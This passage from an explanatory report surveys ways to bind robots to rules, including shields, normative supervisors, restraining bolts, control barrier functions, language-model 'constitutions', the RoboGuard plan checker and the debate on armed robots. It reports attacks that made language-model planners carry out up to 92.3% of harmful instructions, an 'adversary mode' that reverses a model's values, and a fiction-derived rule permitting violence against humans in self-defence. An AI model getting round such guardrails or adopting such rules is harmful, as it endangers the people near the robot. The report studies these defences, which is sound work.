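The first requirement is a model of the danger. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the method's main downside but argue that it is unavoidable, because no filter can identify unsafe actions without some account of what makes them unsafe. The proof also does not apply where the model is wrong. If the water pipe actually delivered 3 litres a second, the shield would still let the valve open at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow before the valve closed.

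The robot must also have at least one permitted action in every state it can reach. The ALMI care robot's original rules don't guarantee this, because a smoke alarm soon after a fall can make it impossible to follow both the fire and fall rules. The robot cannot prevent the fall or the alarm, so its starting position is outside W and no shield exists for those rules. The engineers would find this out before the robot began to train.

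A shield has to stay in place after training. It replaces each dangerous action with a safe one, so the robot may never learn to avoid the dangerous ones itself.

### A supervisor that works out what is permitted

Some rules have exceptions and definitions that are awkward to express in temporal logic. A driver must not proceed at a red light, for example, but may turn right if it is safe. To treat the second rule as an exception to the first, a program needs a definition under which turning right counts as proceeding.

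*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) introduced a supervisor that handles such rules with deontic logic. At each step, the supervisor receives the current state and the possible actions. It translates the state and the rules into logical statements and passes them to a theorem prover, which works out which actions the rules forbid. The learned policy then chooses the best of the remaining actions.

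In Pac-Man, the rule against eating ghosts does not mention the program's possible moves. The researchers therefore added statements about what counts as eating. Moving north counts if a vulnerable ghost is in or next to the cell to the north. In that case, the theorem prover derives a ban on moving north. The ban is deliberately cautious, because the ghost might move away.

If the rules forbid every action, the supervisor selects the "lesser evil". It gives each action a score:

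score = rules followed − rules broken

This score treats all rules as equally important. An action that injured someone but followed two rules of etiquette would score 1, while an action that followed one rule of etiquette and broke another would score 0.

The later tests by Neufeld on the small maze show what the supervisor adds to training.

| Training | Supervisor on during test games? | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games | Games won | Average score |
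|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | No | 851 | 68.5% | 442 |
| Score and penalty | No | 142 | 82.0% | 434 |
| Score only | Yes | 0 | 46.6% | 25 |
| Score and penalty | Yes | 1 | 86.3% | 448 |

The supervisor stopped the violations, but the program that had trained without the rule then played very badly. Neufeld compares this to a car that learns only when it reaches private land that it must turn back. A car that had learned about the restriction earlier would have taken another route from the start. In this game, the program with both the penalty and the supervisor scored slightly higher than the one with no rule.

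The one remaining violation happened when Pac-Man ran into the ghost while eating the power pellet. The supervisor checked the rule before the move, when the ghost was not yet vulnerable, and the move then made it vulnerable. A shield with an accurate model could have anticipated this, because it checks the state that an action would lead to.

The supervisor needs only the facts about the current state, not a model of how the surroundings behave. Engineers can also change its rules without retraining the robot, which they can't do with a penalty built into the policy.

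### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a method named after the devices that control droids in *Star Wars*. The paper's restraining bolt is a list of requirements in temporal logic, each with a reward for meeting it. It can use information that the robot's own program does not have.

In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It receives the positions of people and items but cannot identify anyone or remember who has had what. The bolt requires it to give every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and never to serve alcohol to a minor. The bolt has its own sensors for each guest's identity, age and items received. It sends the robot the extra rewards and a signal showing the robot's progress towards meeting the requirements. The robot can then learn to act on a guest's age without receiving that information.

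In a simulated party with two guests, the robot learned to meet the requirements after about a minute. But De Giacomo and colleagues say they do not guarantee that it will comply, even after training. A bolt works through rewards, so, as with a penalty, the robot may get more reward by ignoring it. The researchers also leave open how large the rewards should be.

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) replaces the rewards for compliance with penalties for violations. A robot complies with "do not serve alcohol to minors" even when no minor is present, so if it earned points for compliance, it could collect more by prolonging the party.

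Separate penalties can also handle contrary-to-duty obligations, such as the firefighting drone's duty to go home if it fails to sound its alarm. AIhub notes that such duties cause problems for many basic methods that enforce constraints in temporal logic. Suppose the drone loses 10 points for failing to sound the alarm and another 5 for then failing to go home. If its loudspeaker is broken, it loses 10 points by going home and 15 by staying, so it goes home. A shield for the alarm rule can't help at this stage, because the drone has already broken the rule.

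Most of this research used learning methods that store a value for every combination of state and action, which is impractical for a robot with many possible states. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler adapted restraining bolts to neural networks in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026). They could no longer calculate the right penalties, so they searched for them by training with different values and testing the results.

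The new version also drops the strict ranking of rules that earlier versions used. In a risky environment, almost anything the robot does slightly raises the chance of breaking its most important rule. Under a strict ranking, the robot may then ignore its other rules and its task altogether. The new version can accept slightly more violations of an important rule in return for far fewer violations of a lesser one. This is more practical, but even the top rule no longer has absolute priority.

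The 2026 experiments still used Pac-Man, with two ghosts in a maze of 5 by 18 cells. The game also supplied the facts the rules refer to. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that relying on such facts being available would be a strong assumption in many real settings, and suggest that a separate program could extract them from camera images.

### Limits on continuous motion

A shield chooses from a list of actions, but a robot's motors accept a continuous range of speeds. Control barrier functions do a similar job for continuous motion. Engineers define a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, describe how a controller can use such a function to keep a system inside its safe set. A common form of the condition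 is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number the engineers choose. The condition lets the robot approach the boundary, but more and more slowly. If h starts at h₀, it stays at or above h₀e^(−αt), which never falls below zero.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. If D is the distance between them in metres, then h = D − 0.5. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at no more than D − 0.5 metres per second. The limit is 2 metres per second at a distance of 2.5 metres, 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre, and zero at 0.5 metres.

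The controller changes the robot's planned movement as little as possible. If the planned speed is u* and the actual speed is u, the controller chooses the u that minimises (u − u*)² while satisfying the condition. If a learned policy proposed 1 metre per second at a distance of 1 metre, the controller would reduce the speed to 0.5 metres per second. The policy could be a neural network that nobody understands, because the controller needs only a proposed speed from it.

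Like a shield, the controller needs an accurate model and at least one permitted action. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the robot has to back away at 0.5 metres per second when they are 1 metre apart. If there is a wall behind it, no possible speed satisfies the condition. A heavy robot also takes time to brake, so limiting its speed may not stop it in time. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) extends the method to systems with limited motors and to cases where a command affects the distance only indirectly, such as when the motors control acceleration. It also discusses experiments on cars and moving robots, so the method has been tried on physical machines as well as in simulation.

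A distance limit is comparatively easy to enforce because sensors can measure the distance and engineers can calculate how each command will change it. Nobody has such a formula for a duty to respect the user. Standing half a metre away may be fine when handing someone a cup but intrusive while they are getting dressed. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) suggests respect for private spaces and cultural notions of decency as possible constraints. A robot can usually detect the walls of a private space, but notions of decency vary between people and situations.

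The main rule in Neufeld's 2022 experiment was an abstract duty to be benevolent at all times. The program had no full definition of benevolence, only the statements that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. In practice, the duty amounted to a ban on eating the ghost. When Neufeld added a rule that explicitly permitted eating it, the programs trained with the penalty again ate 851 ghosts in 1,000 games, as many as the program trained only on the score.

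## Can written rules bind a robot run by a language model?

A language model takes instructions in ordinary language, so unlike Neufeld's Pac-Man program, it does not need someone to define benevolence for it. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed the idea of programming Asimov's laws because the laws were in English. Engineers can now paste the laws into a prompt, the text a language model receives before it produces output. Anyone can read the robot's rules, but whether the robot follows them depends on how the model responds to the text.

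### From an instruction to a movement

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A vision-language model also converts camera images into numbers and processes them together with the text, so its output can depend on what is in front of the robot.

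A language model's output can move a robot in two ways. A planner writes calls to functions that engineers have already programmed, such as `goto("kitchen")`, and ordinary control software carries them out. A vision-language-action model produces the movements itself. Google's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* describes one that takes in text, images and readings of the robot's own position, and outputs a series of numbers that represent the robot's actions.

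Google DeepMind's latest system combines a reasoning model with an action model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid told to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. For tasks with several steps, the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, observes the room, plans the steps and tracks progress, while the action model controls the body. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), developers make the action model available to the reasoning model as a tool, just as they would a navigation program.

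### Why a rule in the prompt is not a barrier

Suppose a robot's prompt contains the rule "Never hand a hot drink to a child", a list of the robot's functions, a camera image and a request to give the coffee to whoever is at the table. Only a child is sitting there. The model assigns probabilities to the function call that hands over the cup and to a reply that declines. The rule might lower the probability of the function call from 60% to 1%, but the call remains possible. If the software picks outputs at random according to their probabilities, the robot has a 63% chance of handing over the coffee at least once in 100 such requests.

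The software can instead pick the most probable output every time. This removes the randomness, but a slightly different picture or wording may still change which output is most probable. A shield, by contrast, deletes the forbidden action from the list, however high a score the learned policy gives it.

As with any robot, the rule can also fail because of a perception error, such as mistaking the child for an adult. An action model adds another difficulty because it outputs a stream of numbers for the joints, with nothing labelled "handing over a drink".

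### Letting a model write the rules

A robot constitution is a list of natural-language rules for a language model that directs a robot. An early one belonged to AutoRT, a Google DeepMind system for directing many robots, which Ahn and colleagues described in 2024. People wrote its rules about safety and the robot's physical limits, and a language model used them to criticise its own proposals. Sermanet and colleagues argue that a hand-written list cannot cover the many kinds of rare danger, so they generated both the dangers and the rules automatically.

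Creating real hazards for a test would be dangerous, so the researchers generated pictures of hazards. They began with frames from videos that robots and people with head-mounted cameras recorded during everyday tasks. For each frame, the vision-language model Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. For example, using the chainsaw to cut off a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table.

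Another part of the ASIMOV benchmark uses only text. For this part, Gemini turned injury reports from the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals into scenes from the injured person's point of view. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the question is whether forgetting to use the guard is undesirable. The benchmark also includes ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction.

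People labelled only 1,140 of the collection's 2.9 million instructions, and the scores are based on comparing the model's answers with those labels. Many of the generated instructions sound good or bad whatever the picture contains, so the researchers also assembled 59 scenes by hand in which the answer depends on the picture. For example, "Place finger under this" is harmless or dangerous depending on the object. The published counts list no human labels for these 59 scenes, so the scores may show little about whether a model uses the picture at all.

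Each generated scene also produced a rule. The chainsaw picture led to "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Sermanet and colleagues tried several ways of turning thousands of such rules into a constitution. They picked some at random, and had a model sort 765 rules by theme and summarise them in 306 lines. Merging gave the best results. In this method, a model considers one candidate rule at a time and adds it only if it neither repeats an existing rule nor creates an ethical conflict.

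They then revised the rules through "auto-amending". A model generates a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats. For Asimov's First Law, the situation was life-saving surgery, and the amendment added the idea of minimising harm. Amendments serve much the same purpose as defeaters in SLEEC rules, but no solver checks them for conflicts. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that their constitutions may contain conflicting rules, and that amended rules tend to move towards similar general ideas.

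### Scores with and without a constitution

Engineers apply a constitution by putting its text at the start of the prompt. In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro received a scene, an instruction and a constitution, and classified the instruction as a violation or not. The score is the percentage of answers that match the human labels, so guessing would score about 50%.

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions in two modes. The normal mode used the model unchanged. The adversary mode simulated a model with bad values by adding an instruction that reversed the model's notions of good and bad but told it to follow any constitution strictly.

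| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 32 generated rules, merged | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules after five rounds of amendment | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws after ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
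| "Good Person", two lines, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, merged and amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3%, compared with 58.6% for no constitution, is the average of the two modes for the longest constitution in the table. Most of the improvement comes from the adversary mode. A model that nobody has tampered with improves from 83.6% to 87.7%, or about four percentage points.

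Even this gain may be overstated. Without a constitution, the model had to judge whether the instruction was undesirable, and Sermanet and colleagues note that this vaguer question put it at a disadvantage. The 84.3% is also the best of 339 results on the same questions, and picking the highest score tends to favour constitutions that were partly lucky. If every label counts equally, chance alone could move a score by about two points in either direction, which is more than the gain from Asimov's laws in normal mode.

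Amending the constitution raised the score of the 32 generated rules but lowered that of Asimov's laws. Before amendment, the 32 rules did worse in normal mode than no constitution. On the hospital scenes, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised that of another model, GPT-4 Turbo, from 90.6% to 92.0%. With six generated rules, Gemini scored 94.7% and GPT-4 Turbo 93.2%, both higher than without a constitution.

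Longer constitutions did better in the adversary mode, probably because detailed rules leave less to the model's notions of good and bad. For example, "Do not exit the fenced area" means the same to a model with bad values as to one with good values. But the longest constitution in the table has about 300,000 characters, which slows the model down and is too much for most people to review. A constitution of 32 rules from science fiction averaged 82.3% and was about one twenty-fourth as long.

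In live demonstrations, the model's answers still depended heavily on how it interpreted the rules. The researchers connected the model to a video call and asked whether a user could cut various things with a knife. It correctly allowed cutting a banana and objected to cutting a hand, citing rule 29, against harming living things. In another session, it objected to cutting a banana because a different rule protected fragile items. It also applied rule 29 to an egg. Sermanet and colleagues do not count the egg as an error, since people disagree about whether using animals for food is wrong.

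### Rules from science fiction

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used the same approach with 824 works of fiction and popular science. Gemini used what it had learned in training, rather than the books and films themselves, to list moments when a machine made an important decision. It then wrote alternative decisions, good and bad, and rules that would have prevented the bad ones. This gave 9,056 questions with 53,384 answers.

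To assemble a constitution of 128 rules, the merging process rejected 1,446 candidates for overlapping with others and 579 for ethical problems. Some of the raw rules reflected the violence of their sources. One, from a play about a robot uprising, allowed violence against humans in immediate self-defence. The amended version banned self-defence that posed any risk to a human.

The evaluation was much smaller than the collection. Three people labelled 264 answers to 51 questions from six works, and the main results use the 189 answers on which all three agreed. The researchers acknowledge that these are likely to be the easiest cases.

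| Source of the decisions | Normal | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| The machines in the stories | 21.2% | Not applicable |
| Gemini with no constitution | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini with Asimov's three laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini with Asimov's three laws, amended once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini with 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

According to the abstract, "generated constitutions" raised the score from 79.4% to 95.8%, and from 23.3% to 92.3% in the adversary mode. But the two top scores come from different constitutions. The 95.8% comes from a lightly amended version of Asimov's laws, which scored below 50% in the adversary mode. In normal mode, Asimov's original laws and the 128 generated rules differ by one answer out of 189.

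The results are too limited to challenge the idea that a very capable machine could lack common sense about its instructions, although Sermanet and colleagues suggest that they do. A model already familiar with *The Terminator* will probably recognise a question about launching a nuclear strike, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the results extend to situations that are new to the model.

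### What the scores measure

Both benchmarks measure how often a model classifies a described or pictured scene the same way people do, but not how a robot behaves over time. For example, the ALMI robot must call for help within four minutes of a fall, and a single picture cannot show whether it did.

*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and similar systems, points out that robots work in a continuous loop in which a single action can immediately change the risks. A robot that correctly agrees to fetch a glass of water may spill some on the way and then have to deal with a wet floor. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) adds that a decision can make sense in words and still be physically unsafe. "Put the knife in the drawer" is a sensible instruction, but a robot carrying it out could hurt someone standing near the path of its arm.

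A single accuracy score also doesn't distinguish between types of error. Refusing to cut a banana and agreeing to cut a hand each count as one wrong answer. And an 88% score doesn't mean a robot will go wrong in 12% of its actions, because the benchmark's cases were chosen to be difficult and most household tasks are easier.

### Newer tests

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, September 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which comes closer to testing whether a model obeys a rule in its prompt. In one part, the prompt states a physical limit on the robot, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and the model has to point to the items in a picture that the robot may handle. An answer counts as a violation if any point lands on a forbidden item. The set has 164 pairs of pictures and limits.

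The models violated the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. *ARC* repeats the paper's looser summary that no major model had a rate below 30%. Both figures are high for explicit rules that the models had been given. Some violations probably came from misjudging the picture rather than ignoring the rule, since a photograph does not show an object's weight, but either error could let an object fall on someone.

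The other parts show how performance falls as the task gets closer to a robot's own.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Identify the likely injury from a written scene | 92.3% on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Determine how an action would affect the risk | 74% for the best model |
| Recognise risks in short videos | 40 points lower than on text for GPT-5, and 27 lower for Claude Opus 4.1 |
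| Find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Smaller models generally did worse, but robots often need a small, fast model on board. Letting models reason more before answering usually reduced violations, especially for the smaller ones. Jindal and colleagues also trained a robotics model on 200 extra examples of checking each object against the limit, and penalised it for pointing at forbidden items. It then had the lowest violation rate of all the models they compared, though again violations were still possible.

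Newer models have replaced those in the study. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. They say it stopped a humanoid when a person was close and had it resume work once the area was clear. It located key events in videos, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds, long enough for an arm moving at half a metre per second to travel almost half a metre.

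The same release introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the reasoning model as a supervisor of the action model. Parada says it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and requests human help when uncertain. This supervision is closer to a governor's work than classifying pictures is, although the supervisor is still a language model.

Google DeepMind does not present any of this as a guarantee. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection, including reasoning about safety before acting and separate low-level systems for avoiding collisions. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and warns that the feature that stops work when people are near is not "a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics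 ER 2* (2026), forbids users from relying on the models for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport. Those terms seem to exclude a robot like ALMI, whose user may depend on it to call an ambulance.

### A formal check after the model

Engineers can get a stronger assurance by having a conventional program check the model's plan before the robot moves. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, RoboGuard. One language model plans, and a second interprets the safety rules. The second model never receives the user's messages, so they cannot change how it interprets the rules.

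The designers gave RoboGuard three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas. While the robot runs, the second model receives these rules, a list of the robot's functions and a map of the places, objects and people the robot has detected. It turns each rule into a formula in temporal logic that applies to this particular map. The formulas combine into one specification:

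φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

Suppose the map shows a chemical spill in the laboratory. From the rule about hazardous areas, the second model might write

□¬goto(laboratory)

which means that the robot must never go to the laboratory. Software converts the formula into a diagram with two states, "no violation yet" and "violation", with no way back from the second. If the planner proposes going to the corridor and then to the laboratory, the software follows the plan through the diagram one step at a time. The first step changes nothing, but the second leads to "violation", so RoboGuard rejects the plan and returns the safety specification in its place. A plan that ends in an acceptable state goes ahead unchanged.

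Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output of this checking stage always satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposes. But this compliance guarantee covers only one of the steps between the rule and the robot's behaviour.

| Step | What performs it | Covered by the proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the spill and add it to the map | Perception software | No |
| Derive "never go to the laboratory" from "avoid hazardous areas" | Second language model | No |
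| Test the plan against the formula | Conventional program | Yes |
| Travel along the corridor without hitting anyone | Navigation and motor control | No |

If the second model overlooked the spill, φ_safe would not mention the laboratory, and the robot would go in without contradicting the theorem.

### What went wrong in the tests

The researchers gave a simulated robot 70 harmful instructions in each of three settings. When the requests were plain, the planner almost always refused, even without RoboGuard. Under deliberate attempts to misuse it, the planner complied with up to 92.3% of the harmful instructions, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or 5.2% under the most demanding attack. RoboGuard blocked none of ten harmless tasks. On a physical wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 harmful plans from one set of attacks. If those trials were independent and typical, the true failure rate could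 still be as high as 8%.

According to Ravichandran and colleagues, the failures occurred because the second model wrote an unsuitable specification, not because the checker missed a violation. In some tests, the second model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. When they stopped this model from reasoning step by step, the share of harmful plans that got through rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. Adding more randomness to its output raised the share to 25.7%. The proof applied equally to every version, so the sixfold difference came entirely from how the model wrote the specification, which the proof does not cover.

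All three rules are also prohibitions, which a robot can usually satisfy by standing still. The tests therefore provide little evidence about duties such as calling for help after a fall. Ravichandran and colleagues say this form of temporal logic may not be appropriate when safety depends on how the robot moves. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) describe a related language, signal temporal logic, which can express limits on continuously changing quantities such as distance. They caution that engineers must balance the model's accuracy, the amount of computation and the type of guarantee.

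### Taking more decisions away from the model

Engineers could remove the second language model and write the formulas themselves. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists an earlier system, Safety Chip, that checks proposed actions against temporal rules, blocks violations and prompts the model to try again. Ravichandran and colleagues note that such systems typically need people to list every safety requirement by hand. Writing the rules by hand avoids a model's translation mistakes, but nobody can list every hazard in a stranger's home in advance. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* makes a similar criticism of methods that depend on libraries of rules from experts.

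*Towards Agentic Robots* also describes RoboSafe, which automatically generates safety checks and runs them on the proposed action and the robot's recent history. It can adapt to more situations than a fixed list, but the checks it generates may be wrong.

A more selective approach restricts the model only where a mistake would be permanent. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), a model chooses strategies, plans reversible exploration and works out why an action failed. Only a separate program, the executor, may release irreversible actions. It also controls the sensing required before those actions and checks whether the robot has reached its goal. If the robot can continue only by taking an irreversible action that the executor cannot safely release, it holds its position. Somebody still has to decide which actions count as irreversible, and in a home the list would have to include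 handing a hot drink to a child.

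## Can a robot obey every rule and still act wrongly?

A robot can obey every rule and still act wrongly for four reasons. It may have a false belief, so that a robot forbidden to hand hot drinks to children gives one to a child it mistakes for an adult. Its rules may have a gap. A principle may have unforeseen results once engineers have turned it into formulas, or the rules themselves may be bad.

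### A refusal recorded as assent

Under its revised rule, the ALMI care robot may not call emergency support in the first minute after a fall if the user is responsive and refuses help. Suppose the robot's speech software classifies 5% of refusals as assent. In those cases the program stores humanAssents as true, so the exception for refusals does not apply and the robot calls emergency support against the user's wishes. The log records a fall, assent and a prompt call, so the robot appears to have followed the rule perfectly. If the errors are independent, a user who refuses help after each of 20 falls has a 64% chance of at least one unwanted call.

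Governors, proofs, shields and plan checkers cannot find this error, because they all assume the stored belief is true. Engineers could have the robot ask twice and call only if it records assent both times. That would cut the misread refusals from 5% to 0.25%. But if the software also misreads 5% of acceptances, the robot would fail to make almost 10% of wanted calls, up from 5%. Somebody has to decide which error is worse, and the fall rule does not settle it. The 0.25% figure is also optimistic, because it treats the two errors as independent. If a blow to the head has slurred the user's speech, the software will probably misread both answers.

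### Telling combatants from civilians

Perception is also central to the dispute about armed robots. International humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians and to direct attacks only at military targets. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that robots could not do this. To tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, a soldier has to understand the intentions behind the person's actions.

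Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, gave three more specific reasons. Sensors can detect that something is a human but not much else, particularly when fighters wear no uniform. Programmers also lack a usable definition of a civilian, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines one only as a person who is not a combatant. Even with good sensors and a definition, a robot would lack the common sense to interpret what it detected. Sharkey's example is the Israeli Harpy, an existing weapon that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives at it. It cannot determine whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

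Sharkey made the same complaint about Arkin's governor for armed drones, which he called a "back-end system" because it relies on other software, not yet built, to identify civilians. He also divided proportionate harm into an easy problem, choosing the weapon that does the least damage, and a hard one, deciding whether to attack at all. The US military already had software for the easy problem. Near a school with 200 children, better software might select a bomb that kills 50 of them, but a human commander has to judge whether any military gain could justify the strike. Arkin's prototype handles the hard problem with its invented table of permitted damage.

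Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, replied that robots should be compared with human soldiers, whose record is dismal. Soldiers take revenge, panic and shoot first to protect themselves. They also fit new information to what they already believe, an error Arkin linked to an American warship's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. Arkin argued that if robots eventually followed the law better than soldiers do, there might even be a moral duty to use them. He conceded that this would come "not soon and not easily", and that recognising targets and wounded fighters remained unsolved problems. He therefore supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards, but opposed an immediate ban.

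Comparing robots with soldiers is reasonable, because banning the robots would be hard to defend if it left more civilians dead. But most of the advantages Arkin claims for robots concern the absence of fear, anger and haste, which would not stop a robot from attacking a civilian it had wrongly classified as a soldier. Holding fire when unsure helps only if the robot estimates its own certainty accurately, since a wrong classification made with high certainty would still pass the governor's test.

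Arkin and Sharkey are closer on where such robots might work. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the robots should operate only in narrow situations in wars between states, not in counter-insurgency. Simple arithmetic supports this restriction. Suppose a program classifies 95% of soldiers and 95% of civilians correctly. Among 990 soldiers and 10 civilians, it would label about 940 soldiers and, on average, half a civilian as targets. Among 10 fighters and 990 civilians, it would label about 10 fighters and 50 civilians as targets, so five out of six targets would be civilians. However, one of Arkin's own examples of a narrow situation is clearing buildings, where civilians often shelter.

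*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends these weapons on legal grounds, arguing that the duty to distinguish governs how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. An anti-tank weapon that might mistake a bulldozer for a tank is lawful where there are no bulldozers, and may be lawful even where there are some. The article also answers the point about intentions. The law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, for instance by dropping their weapons and raising their hands, and the article claims that machines can reliably recognise such gestures.

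This moves much of the responsibility from the machine to the commander who chooses where to use it. That works well for tanks and radars but less well for people out of uniform, and it does not remove the problem of false beliefs. The article cites a rule from a war crimes trial under which commanders and soldiers are judged only on how they assessed the information reasonably available to them. An attacker can therefore comply with the law and still kill someone too badly wounded to fight.

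Better perception might not end the dispute either. *Robots and Respect* accepts that the case for letting machines select targets in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually acknowledge, but defends the intuition that something is still wrong with the practice.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, but states have not agreed on specific prohibitions. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a conference in Geneva that November gave government experts two years to develop an international instrument but left open whether it would be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross had wanted negotiations to start immediately on a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people.

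### A patient in pain who has finished her exercises

A robot with entirely true beliefs can still do harm if its rules leave something out. The SLEEC@run.time rehabilitation robot has a rule, S2, for a patient who is not exercising during a training session. In shortened form:

- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless she did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage her,
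- unless she has already been encouraged, in which case ask her on the screen how to proceed,
- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session and alert the nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues translate these clauses so that each defeater counts only if all the earlier ones are true. Let e mean that she is not exercising, f that she fell short of the expected repetitions, u that the robot has already encouraged her, and p that she has a physical problem. The rule becomes:

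- e ∧ ¬f → show the next exercise
- e ∧ f ∧ ¬u → encourage
- e ∧ f ∧ u ∧ ¬p → ask on the screen
- e ∧ f ∧ u ∧ p → suspend the session and alert the nurse

Suppose a patient completes all her repetitions and stops with a sharp pain in her knee. Then e and p are true but f is false, so only the first formula applies. The robot waits a minute and shows her the next exercise. It never checks p, even if its sensors have detected the pain correctly.

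The same thing happens in other cases. With e and p both true, there are four possibilities.

| Fell short of the expected repetitions? | Already encouraged? | What the robot does for a patient in pain |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Shows the next exercise |
| No | Yes | Shows the next exercise |
| Yes | No | Encourages her |
| Yes | Yes | Suspends the session and alerts the nurse |

The robot alerts the nurse in one case out of four. Under this rule, the patient with the sore knee would get help only after attempting another exercise, falling short and being recorded as encouraged. Feng and colleagues read a chain of defeaters so that the last true one decides, and on that reading the robot would alert the nurse in all four cases.

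De Sanctis and colleagues defend this order as a way to avoid interrupting a session when the patient merely lacks motivation. That makes sense for a patient who stops early, but not for one who has finished. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program, which is reasonable if that program checks for them.

Even then, the enforcer's obligations override tasks that the robot has already planned. If the main program decided to pause the session, rule S2 could still require the next exercise a minute later. The main program would have to prevent the rule from applying, for instance by marking the session as over. Moderate pain is also a problem, because it may be too mild to trigger the main program's check but still be a good reason not to start another exercise.

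Engineers could repair the rule by adding "and has no physical problem" to its first condition and writing a separate rule that alerts the nurse whenever the patient has one. But the nurse would then hear about every minor ache, which the original order was meant to avoid. The rule added after the expert interviews, for patients who complain of tiredness, does not help, because it also makes the robot respond with encouragement unless the patient prefers to exercise in silence.

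### A smart home that would not evacuate

Engineers can also start from a respectable moral principle and get a result nobody wanted. The principle of double effect, from Catholic theology, covers actions with both good and bad consequences. It permits such an action if the person intends some good consequence and no bad one, does not use a bad consequence as the means to a good one, and does more good than harm overall.

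Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, describe what happened when researchers programmed this principle into Juno, a system that can apply several ethical theories. The example is a smart home that can turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. A fire breaks out at night. The program contains a few common-sense links:

- The lights are on if the home turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daytime.
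- People leave if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or there is no danger in the house.

Each consequence has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. Having the lights on scores −1 because it uses electricity, and people being safe scores +10. The paper lists no other utilities, so the rest count as 0 here. The obvious choice is to turn on the lights and evacuate. The table shows whether that choice meets the five conditions in Juno's version of the principle.

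| Condition | In this example | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The action itself is not bad | Both actions score 0 | Yes |
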